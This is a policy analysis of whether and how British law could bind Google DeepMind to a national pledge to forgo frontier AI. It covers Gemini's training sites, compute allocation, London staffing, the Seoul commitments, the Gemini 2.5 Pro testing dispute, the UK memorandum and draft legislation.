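Google trains Gemini on tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips it designs itself. It installs them in pods, which are groups of chips connected by very fast links. Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes training the largest of them on pods in more than one data centre. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes several pods of 8,960 chips each, also in more than one data centre.

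In the Gemini 2.5 run, the pods worked on different batches of data at the same time. After each step they combined their results, so every copy of the model stayed identical. All the pods have to wait for the slowest link, so it is convenient to use sites that are close together. Adding a pod in Britain to a group in the American Midwest would be awkward, but possible.

Neither report names the sites. Google disclosed in 2022 that it had trained PaLM, an earlier language model, in Oklahoma. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, argued in 2024 that Google was preparing groups of neighbouring campuses in Iowa, Nebraska and Ohio for joint training runs. This evidence suggests that Google trains Gemini in the United States, but it is a few years old and Google also has TPUs in Europe and Asia, so it does not prove that every part of every Gemini model was trained there.

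Google has data centres in Britain. It has offered cloud computing from London since 2017, and in September 2025 it opened a $1 billion data centre at Waltham Cross, just north of the city. Google said the centre was meant to meet demand for services such as Cloud, Search and Maps. A Google subsidiary has also sought permission to build on a much larger site in Thurrock, Essex.

These buildings can run AI models. In 2025 Google Cloud began to offer British customers a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of its smaller models, that would process their requests inside the country. Running a model is much easier than training one, because a small group of chips can answer each request independently, while a frontier training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks or months. But the same TPUs can often do both, so a British data centre could adapt an existing model to a new task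 or take a share of a larger training run. Whether it could train a frontier model by itself would depend on how many chips Google installed there and how it connected them.

Britain's power over Gemini would grow if Google trained more of it at sites like these, because British inspectors could enter them. For the same reason, Google would have an incentive to keep frontier training out of Britain if it expected a pledge.

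### What 7.4 million kilowatt-hours can power

The British company's energy use gives a rough check on whether it could be running a training site itself. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 0.84 megawatts over the year's 8,784 hours. The total includes heating as well as electricity, and the company estimated part of it because its readings were incomplete.

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest AI sites, has a planned capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. At full power, it would use as much energy in a little over six hours as DeepMind Technologies Limited uses in a year.

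However, 0.84 megawatts would matter under a treaty as strict as MIRI's. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, networking and cooling, so 0.84 megawatts could power about 600 of them. They would reach the draft's upper limit on a training run in less than three weeks, while sixteen would need two years. A company could therefore break the treaty using no more electricity than some large offices, and an inspector who looked only at electricity bills might not notice.

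The accounts of DeepMind Technologies Limited make it very unlikely that the company runs a large training site. Its computer equipment has no remaining book value, and its notes on emissions refer to leased offices with LED lighting and ventilation that responds to demand.

DeepMind's accounts do not show where its researchers' experiments run. The company counts energy only from operations it controls. If someone in London starts an experiment on Google's TPUs, the electricity is counted in the consumption of the data centre that runs it, whether in Oklahoma or Hertfordshire. The accounts would therefore look the same even if the London researchers were using a thousand times more computing than their offices could power.

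### How Google shares out its chips

Researchers at Google DeepMind have to compete for those TPUs with the rest of the company, according to a May 2026 Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives and based mostly on interviews with former employees. Google's search business wants the chips, and so does its cloud division, which had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told the reporter that three groups inside Google compete for every TPU.

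Google said it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for allocating computing to its most important priorities. Pichai has said the company's leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs for its most advanced models. This helps the people working on Gemini more than others in the lab.

Before the 2023 merger, researchers at Google Brain had more say over their own share of computing. Each received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. Researchers pooled their credits or borrowed from colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. Google still sets aside some computing for individual researchers, but the former employee Andrew Dai said that it becomes scarce whenever the company trains a large model. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one such training run, and some people abandoned their work.

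Dai left because he did not expect to get enough computing to improve how AI understands images. He said researchers who want more chips now tend to choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said of the pressure to work on language models, "you won't have any accelerators if you don't." When Anna Goldie was about to leave and start a company, Google offered her more computing to stay.

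These accounts come from people who later founded or joined start-ups, and some of them now have an interest in making Google sound bureaucratic. But Pichai himself said the company was "compute constrained in the near term", and nobody in the article disputed that managers decide which projects get the chips.

Google can therefore stop a research project in London by giving the project's chips to someone else, without closing an office or dismissing anyone. Alphabet would already have the means to honour a British pledge if it wanted to.

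If Alphabet did not want to cooperate, the shortage of chips would weaken the British pledge. If Britain barred the London staff from frontier research, their TPUs would go to researchers elsewhere in Google and to paying customers, who are already waiting for them. The amount of computing Alphabet uses for frontier AI might not fall. Google would lose the London researchers' ideas and skill, which still matter. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini before co-founding a start-up, told Bloomberg that success in AI depends on who has the most computing and on "who can actually use it better".

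### How many people work in London

The British company's accounts contain no official count of the lab's London staff, because the company employs nobody. The best available figures are estimates. Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind* puts the lab's worldwide staff at about 6,000 in 2025. FutureSearch's *What will DeepMind Technologies Limited's reported average UK headcount for FY2027 be*, a forecast, puts the British staff at roughly 1,000 to 2,000. If both are right, between a sixth and a third of the lab's staff work in Britain.

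Staff costs allow a rough check on the headcount. The £1,012 million total would average about £500,000 a person for 2,000 people, or over £1 million for 1,000. A headcount near the top of that range looks more plausible, although leading AI researchers earn a great deal, much of it in Alphabet shares, and the total includes "other related costs". FutureSearch also reports that about 300 London staff joined the union drive over military contracts, and that recognition could extend to as many as 1,000 workers.

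It is not clear which company employs the lab's researchers in Britain. Google's main British business had 7,029 staff in 2024, down from 7,422 a year earlier, according to City AM's *Google DeepMind* news page, but that total may or may not include them. If it does, they work for an English company, and Britain could regulate that company's activities even when it sent the researchers abroad. If an American company employs them directly, Britain would have to rely mainly on the fact that they work on its territory. Either connection would be enough for Britain to regulate work done in London.

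Google DeepMind's position in the European job market has weakened. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. In 2022–23 Google DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires by these companies across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 it made only 18.6% of them. Its worldwide research and engineering staff still grew by about 27% a year from 2022, so the smaller share does not mean that its London office shrank. Competitors hired faster, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their London offices.

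Anthropic's and OpenAI's London offices give DeepMind staff who want to continue frontier research an alternative to moving to California, but only while Britain allows that research. A British pledge would presumably cover those offices too, so their researchers would also have to change their work or leave the country.

### What London adds to Gemini

Some of the London staff certainly work on Gemini. An engineer who spoke to Nolan for an earlier article mentioned a Gemini area in the London office. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that, over the previous year, the lab had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors, who built its system for predicting protein shapes. Nolan recounts that some moved to Gemini-related projects and others to fields such as genomics and nuclear fusion.

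It is hard to tell how much Gemini depends on Google DeepMind's British staff. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people but does not group them by office. Even if all of a British staff of 2,000 had contributed, at least a third of the people listed would have worked outside Britain. The true share is probably higher, since many of the London staff work on science, robotics or safety.

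A head count can also understate London's importance. A team of twenty might be the only people who understand an essential part of the training process, and Google could struggle to replace them quickly. Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would know whether London has such teams. A British government would need to find out before it could judge whether its pledge would delay Gemini by a week or a year.

### Where the weights are

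Google has not disclosed where it keeps the master copies of Gemini's weights. The British company's accounts do not list any model as an asset, but they would not list a model the company had developed through its own research, so they do not show who owns the weights.

Copies of Gemini model weights have almost certainly been in Britain. If Google processes requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash inside the country, it must keep a copy of that model's weights there. Google also sells versions of Gemini that run on machines in customers' own buildings, which could put further copies in Britain outside Google's data centres. None of this shows that the weights of its strongest unreleased models are there.

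London researchers can work on those models without a local copy by sending instructions over Google's network to machines in another country and receiving only the results. A British ban on holding frontier weights could therefore leave the office's daily work almost unchanged, unless it also covered remote access.

British authorities could order Google to delete any copies of Gemini's weights on British territory, or seize the machines that hold them. But the weights are computer files, and Google can copy them between data centres quickly and cheaply. Removing a British copy would interrupt service for the customers who relied on it, while Gemini kept running everywhere else.

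## What Britain has obtained from the lab by voluntary agreement

Since 2023 British ministers have asked Google to let officials test its models and to explain how it manages their risks, and Google has often agreed.

The officials work at the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the most capable models. It has no legal power to make anyone hand over a model. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute had about 100 staff in May 2026, some of them from the intelligence agencies, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Gemini. It gives its results to the developer, which tries to fix the problems.

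Such a test is more useful before release, when the company can still fix a problem or delay the model. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a House of Commons committee that Britain had secured a "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" at its first AI summit in 2023. The practice has been looser. In a parliamentary answer in October 2025, a minister said that the institute tests models both before and after release, "in voluntary collaboration" with developers (republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

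### The promises made at Seoul

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which the UK government published on 21 May 2024. The list of signatories, shown in Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, has a single entry for "Google / Google DeepMind" and does not specify which of Alphabet's companies made the commitments.

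Each signatory promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, set thresholds in advance for intolerable risks, and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not reduce the risks enough, it would not develop or deploy the model, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Google has therefore already promised to forgo frontier AI under some conditions, but it chooses the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

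Under the commitments, companies should take advice on their thresholds from their "home governments", as appropriate, and the thresholds should fit any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. The commitments don't define "home governments". If Britain signed a restraint agreement, it could argue that it was one of Google DeepMind's home governments and that the lab should adjust its thresholds. Google could reply that its home government was in Washington.

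No court could settle that argument, because Google did not make a contract. English courts enforce a promise if it is made in a deed, a formal document with special signing rules, or as part of a bargain in which each side gives something and both intend to be legally bound. The companies at Seoul made only a public declaration, and Parliament has passed no law requiring them to keep it. If Google broke the commitments, Britain could complain and publicise the breach, but it could not seek a fine or an order to comply.

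### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Ten months after Seoul, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing anything about its safety tests. The activist group PauseAI UK later organised a protest by members of both Houses of Parliament and the devolved legislatures. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, up from the 60 reported at the time. One signatory, Des Browne, has since proposed a British ban on superintelligence.

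Most of the dates below come from a PauseAI background document, which links to Google's announcement and an archived copy of the first model card, the document in which Google normally summarises its safety tests. The August entry comes from TIME, which had the letter before publication.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no safety report |
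| 9 April | Google does not answer Fortune's questions about whether the institute tested it |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | Google adds details of its tests and mentions outside testers, but does not name them |
| June | A longer technical report appears, still without the testers' names |
| 29 August | PauseAI UK publishes the letter; Google says the institute did receive the model, but only after its release |

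The letter accused Google of failing to honour its commitments and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". One complaint was the delay, which the letter put at a month, though the first model card took 22 days and the fuller version 34.

Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, had said in April that the company had already run safety tests and would publish the results when the model left its experimental stage. But within days of the release, Google had opened the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions according to TIME. Doshi's defence would be fair for a small trial, but the parliamentarians were right that a model the public can use has been deployed, even if Google calls it experimental.

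They also complained of secrecy. One of the Seoul commitments is to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved in assessing a model's risks, "if at all". A company could comply by saying that no government had tested the model, but Google did not say for almost five months whether any had. PauseAI considers this an explicit violation, and that seems right, because Google had by then published three documents about the model's safety and could have named the institute in any of them. Google could argue that it complied in the end, since the commitment sets no deadline.

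The late delivery to the institute is harder to call a breach. The commitments require companies to assess a model before deploying it, but they only have to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI argues only that Google violated the spirit of this promise. The delay was still the most serious part of the affair for Britain, because the institute could not have warned Google about a problem before the public had the model.

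Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the company as saying that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI" during development, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The statement was true, but it gave no indication that the institute received the model after its release.

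The government avoided saying whether Google had kept its promises. When an MP asked the technology secretary this in July, the junior minister Feryal Clark answered that signatories were expected "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed a new safety framework from Google, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The government had no penalty to impose, and the institute needed Google's cooperation for the next model.

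Google did better with Gemini 3, listing the institute among the bodies that had early access when it announced the model in November 2025. The letter may have helped, but Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) noted that Google had given the institute access to earlier generations of Gemini, so the company may have gone back to its usual practice.

### The partnership of December 2025

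On 11 December 2025, less than four months after the letter, the government published a wider agreement with the lab, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, signed for Britain and Hassabis for the lab. But the party on the lab's side is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, which the memorandum calls "Google DeepMind".

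It was sensible to make Google LLC the party to the memorandum, because DeepMind Technologies Limited could not have delivered what the memorandum offers. That choice also meant the memorandum did not lapse when Hassabis stopped being chief executive in August 2026. The memorandum runs for 36 months, to about the end of 2028.

Much of what Britain has obtained concerns science. British researchers get priority access to the lab's scientific tools. *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists these as AlphaEvolve for designing algorithms, AlphaGenome for studying DNA, WeatherNext for forecasting and an "AI co-scientist" that proposes hypotheses. Google also promised to open its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026. The laboratory would use robots and Gemini to make and analyse hundreds of materials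 a day, in search of better superconductors and other new materials.

The memorandum also promises the AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to the lab's frontier models, but does not define the phrase. Google could give the institute a model a month before release or a day before, with or without the safeguards that block dangerous answers, and claim to have kept its word. Testers need time to find weaknesses, and if they can't switch the safeguards off, they may underestimate what the model could do for someone who gets around them.

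The two sides also agreed to do research together. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists three subjects: how to monitor the written reasoning a model produces before answering, how a model can harm people's wellbeing even while following their instructions correctly, and how AI affects the economy.

Becoming the lab's research partner may make it harder for the institute to criticise the lab. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, asked William Isaac, the lab's director of responsibility, about this. Isaac did not directly address the institute's objectivity, but said that the research was separate from the lab's other dealings with the institute, that it concerned future questions rather than current models, and that the results would be public. No money changes hands, which removes one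 source of pressure, but the institute still relies on Google for models.

A minister told the House of Lords that by February 2026 the work had begun but was "still in its early phases for many commitments" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Either side can leave the memorandum at any time. It is "voluntary, not legally binding", and so has no exit clause. Google could withdraw the institute's access to its models, the scientists' priority access or its own researchers' time. It could also close the laboratory, though that would be more expensive and more visible than withdrawing access.

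Britain could withdraw its researchers and its help with scientific data. Google would then lose free testing by specialists and the reassurance that a government's involvement gives customers. But Britain has little else to bargain with under this agreement. Taking part is supposed to "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google when it competes for public contracts, so ministers could not openly use those contracts to reward the lab for giving the institute more access or punish it for giving less.

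### The institute's access in late 2026

In September 2026 the American government showed that it could interrupt these arrangements even if British companies and ministers kept their promises. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An American official told Politico that the government made the request "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model".

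On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news abroad. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that British ministers had lobbied for the reversal.

Google's position during those weeks is unclear. The September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Butcher's summary of the Telegraph article includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again. The White House may have made the same request to Google without anyone reporting it. The official referred to every new frontier model, which suggests that the policy also covered Gemini, since Google is an American company like the other two.

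The gap in the evidence matters because Google announced a major model during the episode. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 September Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and release it only on a restricted basis. It is not publicly known whether the British institute had tested the model by then.

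As of late 2026, Britain has a promise of priority access from Google that should run for two more years, and the American government apparently does not object. Ministers do not publish a list of the models the institute receives. When asked in January about the institute's access to rival companies' models, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

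### Whose goodwill the access depends on

The lab's London roots may explain part of this cooperation. Google DeepMind has worked with the institute since it opened, its former chief executive signed the memorandum, and few governments have an agreement like it. Isaac called the institute "the crown jewel of all of the safety institutes". Being nearby also exposes the lab to British criticism. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby, although other companies had also broken safety promises.

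However, American companies founded outside London have been at least as forthcoming. In 2024, Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI gave it o1, both before release, and the institute published the results with its American counterpart. A few months later, Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model to the public. If the lab's British origins had made it unusually open with Britain, Google should have been the one to share its model before release. The institute's skill and its free tests explain the companies' cooperation better than British origins do.

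The record better supports the view that access depends on the consent of Google in California, where it now makes its decisions about Gemini. Google decided when to give the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro and when to admit having done so, and an American company is the party to the memorandum. Even Hassabis, when he proposed stronger oversight in July 2026, wanted the United States to create a standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

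The access still has value. Google has good reasons to keep granting it, and Narayan's lobbying suggests that Britain has some influence in Washington too. But Google gives up very little by letting the institute test a model, and it gets useful safety work in return. It would give up far more by stopping frontier development. Google is not publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a Gemini model because Britain asked, so its cooperation on testing is weak evidence that it would cooperate with a pledge.

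Such a case would be the best evidence that British goodwill matters to Google. The dates when the institute received each Gemini model would also help, especially if outsiders could compare them with the dates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If Google consistently gave the institute more time than its rivals did, the London connection would probably be part of the reason.

Gemini 4 could be an especially good test of whether the lab's ties to Britain matter more than a request from its own government. If the White House did ask Google to hold the model back in September, the answer depends on whether Google gave it to the institute anyway or waited until the White House changed its mind. In their 2025 letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to publish this information for every release, including who tested the model and when.

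## What British law would need to make a pledge bind the lab

Narayan told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the AI Security Institute's scientists were evaluating Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, which the company had announced twelve days earlier (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Narayan credited recent talks with the labs and the American government for this access, but did not say when Google had handed the model over. It is still unclear whether Google waited for the White House to change its position.

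Either way, Google could lawfully have refused. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including that ministers have no statutory power to obtain a model or halt its deployment, and that there are too few controls on how companies train models and use them internally. A government that pledged to forgo frontier AI would have to make new law before it could hold Google DeepMind to the pledge.

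### From a minister's statement to an order

The pledge might begin as a statement by the prime minister, such as the one Andy Burnham made on 30 November 2026, when he told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check the developers' work, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

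None of this would require Britain or anyone else to give up frontier AI. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. He had spoken to Demis Hassabis two days earlier about the pace of progress, but Hassabis had not run Gemini since at least August and could not have promised to stop it.

If Burnham had promised that Britain would forgo frontier AI, the promise might have bound the country in international law. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because its leaders had publicly said it would. But the promise would have placed no duty on Google, because English courts have held since the *Case of Proclamations* in 1610 that the government cannot create an offence just by announcing one.

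A treaty would be firmer, but it would still bind only the state. Ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the Commons can block ratification by repeatedly voting against it. Even after ratification, British courts do not enforce a treaty against private companies unless Parliament has put it into domestic law. In 1989, the House of Lords applied the same principle when creditors of the bankrupt International Tin Council tried to recover its debts from the states that had set it up by treaty, and refused to base a claim on a treaty that Parliament had not enacted.

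An Act of Parliament can bind companies, but it must make clear which ones, because courts presume that Parliament does not mean to regulate what foreigners do abroad. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in 2021 to KBR Inc., an American engineering company. The Serious Fraud Office was investigating KBR's British subsidiary, and when an executive of the parent came to London for a meeting, the office handed her a demand for documents held overseas. The court ruled that the statute behind the demand did not reach a foreign company with no business of its own in Britain. Google does far more business in Britain than KBR Inc. did, but if an Act applied simply to "any person", Google LLC could make the same argument.

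The last stage is an order to a named company, which a minister can give only if an Act grants the power. The order can go to a company other than the one that worries the government. In October 2022 ministers ordered 35 telecoms operators to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The operators had to obey because they ran networks in Britain. With a similar power over AI, ministers could order British data centres and businesses to stop using a Google model without giving Google LLC an order.

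### How Britain outlawed chemical weapons

Britain has already turned one international ban into criminal law that applies to its companies abroad. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and the government ratified the treaty the following month. British governments usually legislate before ratifying, so that the country does not breach a treaty on the day it takes effect.

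The 1996 Act forbids anyone to use, develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon, or to take part in transferring one. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The ban covers everyone in Britain, as well as British nationals and companies incorporated in the United Kingdom when they act abroad. By including companies, Parliament went further than the Convention required.

The Act also contains many of the provisions that an AI ban would need. Anyone making or keeping the most dangerous chemicals for a permitted purpose, such as medical research, needs a licence. International inspectors may enter British premises. Ministers can serve a notice on whoever holds a suspected weapon and eventually have it destroyed. An AI Act could similarly require licences for medium-sized training runs, admit inspectors to data centres, and let ministers order a named operator to shut down a cluster.

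However, the 1996 Act left a gap that would matter for Google DeepMind. In general, an accomplice is guilty only if the person they helped commits an offence. A foreigner who made a chemical weapon abroad committed no offence under the British Act, so a chemist in Sheffield who advised them might not have either. Parliament dealt with this in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which made it a crime to help a foreigner do abroad what the 1996 Act forbids.

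A London researcher who helps Google LLC train a model in Ohio is in much the same position as the chemist. If Parliament copied only the 1996 Act, the new law might not cover the way the lab normally works, so Parliament would also need to copy the 2001 offence in some form.

Chemical weapons are also an easier case than AI would be, because the United States has renounced them too. Britain, unlike the United States, has joined the treaty banning cluster munitions. The Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010 makes it an offence to use or make these weapons, or to help anyone else do so, and it applies to British nationals and companies abroad. But Parliament added a defence for people taking part in military operations with allies outside the treaty, because British forces expected to keep working with American ones.

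In a law on frontier AI, Parliament would have to decide whether to give London researchers a defence for helping with an American model, and how broad to make it. Without a defence, researchers who helped would commit a crime. A broad defence would let them carry on as before, and the pledge would stop little except training in Britain.

### Four ways to write the ban

Suppose Parliament adopted the MIRI draft's limit and banned training runs above 10^24 operations. It could ban them in Britain, ban British companies from conducting them anywhere, or ban people in Britain and British nationals from taking part. It could also ban the supply of the resulting models to British users. The table shows how the first three versions would apply to the lab.

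| What happens | Ban on training in Britain | Ban on training by British companies | Ban on participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google LLC trains a model at its Waltham Cross data centre | Covered | Not covered | Covers the staff in Britain |
| DeepMind Technologies Limited trains a model in Ohio | Not covered | Covered | Covers British nationals, and staff in Britain |
| London researchers employed by an American sister company help Google LLC train a model in Ohio | Not covered | Not covered | Covers the researchers |
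| A British citizen in California works on Google LLC's run in Ohio | Not covered | Not covered | Covers the British citizen |
| Google LLC trains a model in Ohio using only American staff in America | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A ban on training in Britain would be the easiest version to justify and police, because it would apply to every Alphabet company on British territory. But Google appears to train Gemini mainly in the United States, so the ban might not stop any current training run.

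Copyright law already has this limit. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, a London company, for copying its photographs to train an image generator. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, recounts that by the trial Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in Britain and dropped that part of its claim. Stability AI's being British did not help Getty, because British copyright law governs copying that happens in Britain.

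Narayan has nonetheless argued that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so the country has in effect banned superintelligence. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that this was "overstating the position". A developer may train on its own material or buy licences, and if it copies work without permission, it usually risks a lawsuit from the owners rather than prosecution. Narayan also argues that Britain lacks the electricity and data centres to build superintelligence, but that is a current practical limit rather than a legal ban.

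A ban on training in Britain would also need a rule for runs spread over several countries. Google already combines pods in different data centres. If a British pod performed 0.5% of a run of 10^26 operations, its share would be 5 × 10^23 operations, half the legal limit. The Act should therefore count the whole run if any part of it takes place in Britain.

A ban on training by British companies, if modelled on the Chemical Weapons Act, would apply to DeepMind Technologies Limited even in Ohio. But that company has no chips or employees, so it is hard to see how it could conduct a training run. Google LLC could order the run, another American company could own the machines, and a third could employ the researchers.

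Parliament could widen the ban so that British companies may not contribute to a forbidden run. DeepMind Technologies Limited sells research to the rest of Alphabet, so it would probably have to stop selling anything that went into Gemini. The ban would also cover the researchers' employer if that were an English company, but if it were American, Alphabet could bypass the British company.

To reach individual researchers, Parliament would have to regulate what people do, regardless of who pays them. The law would need to state that someone in London can take part in a training run in Ohio. The Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's law against hacking, offers a model because its main offences apply if either the hacker or the target computer is in Britain. Similar wording would cover a researcher who started or adjusted an American run from a London office.

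Deciding what counts as taking part is harder. Writing the training code clearly counts and running the payroll presumably doesn't, but it is unclear whether a researcher takes part by publishing a method that Google puts into Gemini two years later. Unless the Act exempted safety testing, it could even cover the AI Security Institute's staff, because developers use their findings to improve models. The exemption would have to be narrow, because Google could describe much of its work on Gemini as making it safer.

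A participation ban could also apply to British nationals abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Act does. A British engineer in California would then commit a crime by doing a job that was legal there, though an American colleague doing the same job would not. That is acceptable for chemical weapons because almost every country forbids them. Parliament would find it harder to defend for work that the restraint agreement allowed the United States to continue.

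**Supply to British users.** Britain could forbid Google to offer a model to people in Britain even if Google trained it in Ohio using only American staff in America, a case that none of the first three versions covers. The Online Safety Act 2023 already applies to foreign websites that have a significant number of British users or aim their services at Britain.

Google could respond by keeping the model out of Britain, as companies already do to some extent. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

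A supply ban would therefore put pressure on Google but harm British users. A pledge to forgo development does not require such a ban either. Forethought's case for a country like Britain not building its own frontier AI depends on access to other countries' models, which a supply ban would cut off.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

A bill before Parliament combines several of these approaches, although it targets superintelligence rather than all frontier AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

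On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement through the G20. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Sobel's higher figure of more than 125 parliamentarians counts supporters of ControlAI's wider campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

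The government said the bill was not the right approach but left room for narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A few days earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed such risks. Those powers might resemble a supply ban, but they would not stop anyone from training a model.

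The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, was set for Friday 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills of this kind very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. This one has almost no chance without the government's support, and it had not become law by early December.

ControlAI's published draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can defeat or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill would make it an offence to develop such a system or recklessly risk developing one.

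The draft's restrictions would apply well before anyone built superintelligence. They cover work designed to materially improve certain abilities, including hacking and manipulating people. A court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence if a developer's work had produced such an improvement. Many general improvements to a frontier model could meet that test, so the bill might restrict much of what Google DeepMind does now.

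The draft also bans work on AI systems that carry out AI research with little human direction. That could affect AlphaEvolve, the lab's system for designing algorithms, which Google has used to make Gemini's training slightly faster. Whether the ban covers AlphaEvolve would depend on how far people approve its methods in advance at each stage.

The clause on territory is the most important one for a lab split between two countries. An offence requires activity in the United Kingdom, and activity meets that test if a "substantial part" of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. Anyone who directs that activity from abroad counts as engaging in it. A court could look at who approved the funding, set the technical goals, and allocated the staff and chips.

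If researchers in London did a substantial part of the technical work on a Gemini model, Google LLC could therefore be guilty even though the chips were in Ohio. It would not matter which company employed the researchers. This would partly close the gap left by a ban that covered only training in Britain or by British companies.

The draft leaves unclear whether "the activities" means the entire project or each person's own work, which matters if London's contribution is small. If it means the entire project, and London did only a twentieth of the work, the researchers might escape liability along with Google LLC. If it means each person's own work, a researcher who wrote training code in London did all of it in Britain and could be guilty of facilitating the project. Parliament would need to settle the meaning before using the draft against a lab like Google DeepMind.

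ControlAI's draft is also weaker than the Chemical Weapons Act because it exempts activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, whoever carries them out. DeepMind Technologies Limited could send engineers to Ohio to do all the work there, and neither the company nor the engineers would break the law.

### Powers ministers already have

Ministers can already block or undo a deal that threatens national security, under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The Act covers only deals completed on or after 12 November 2020, so it does not apply to Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 or to the change in November 2019, when DeepMind Holdings Limited became the British company's registered controller. Ministers had narrower powers over mergers in 2014, but the time limit for using them on Google's purchase expired long ago.

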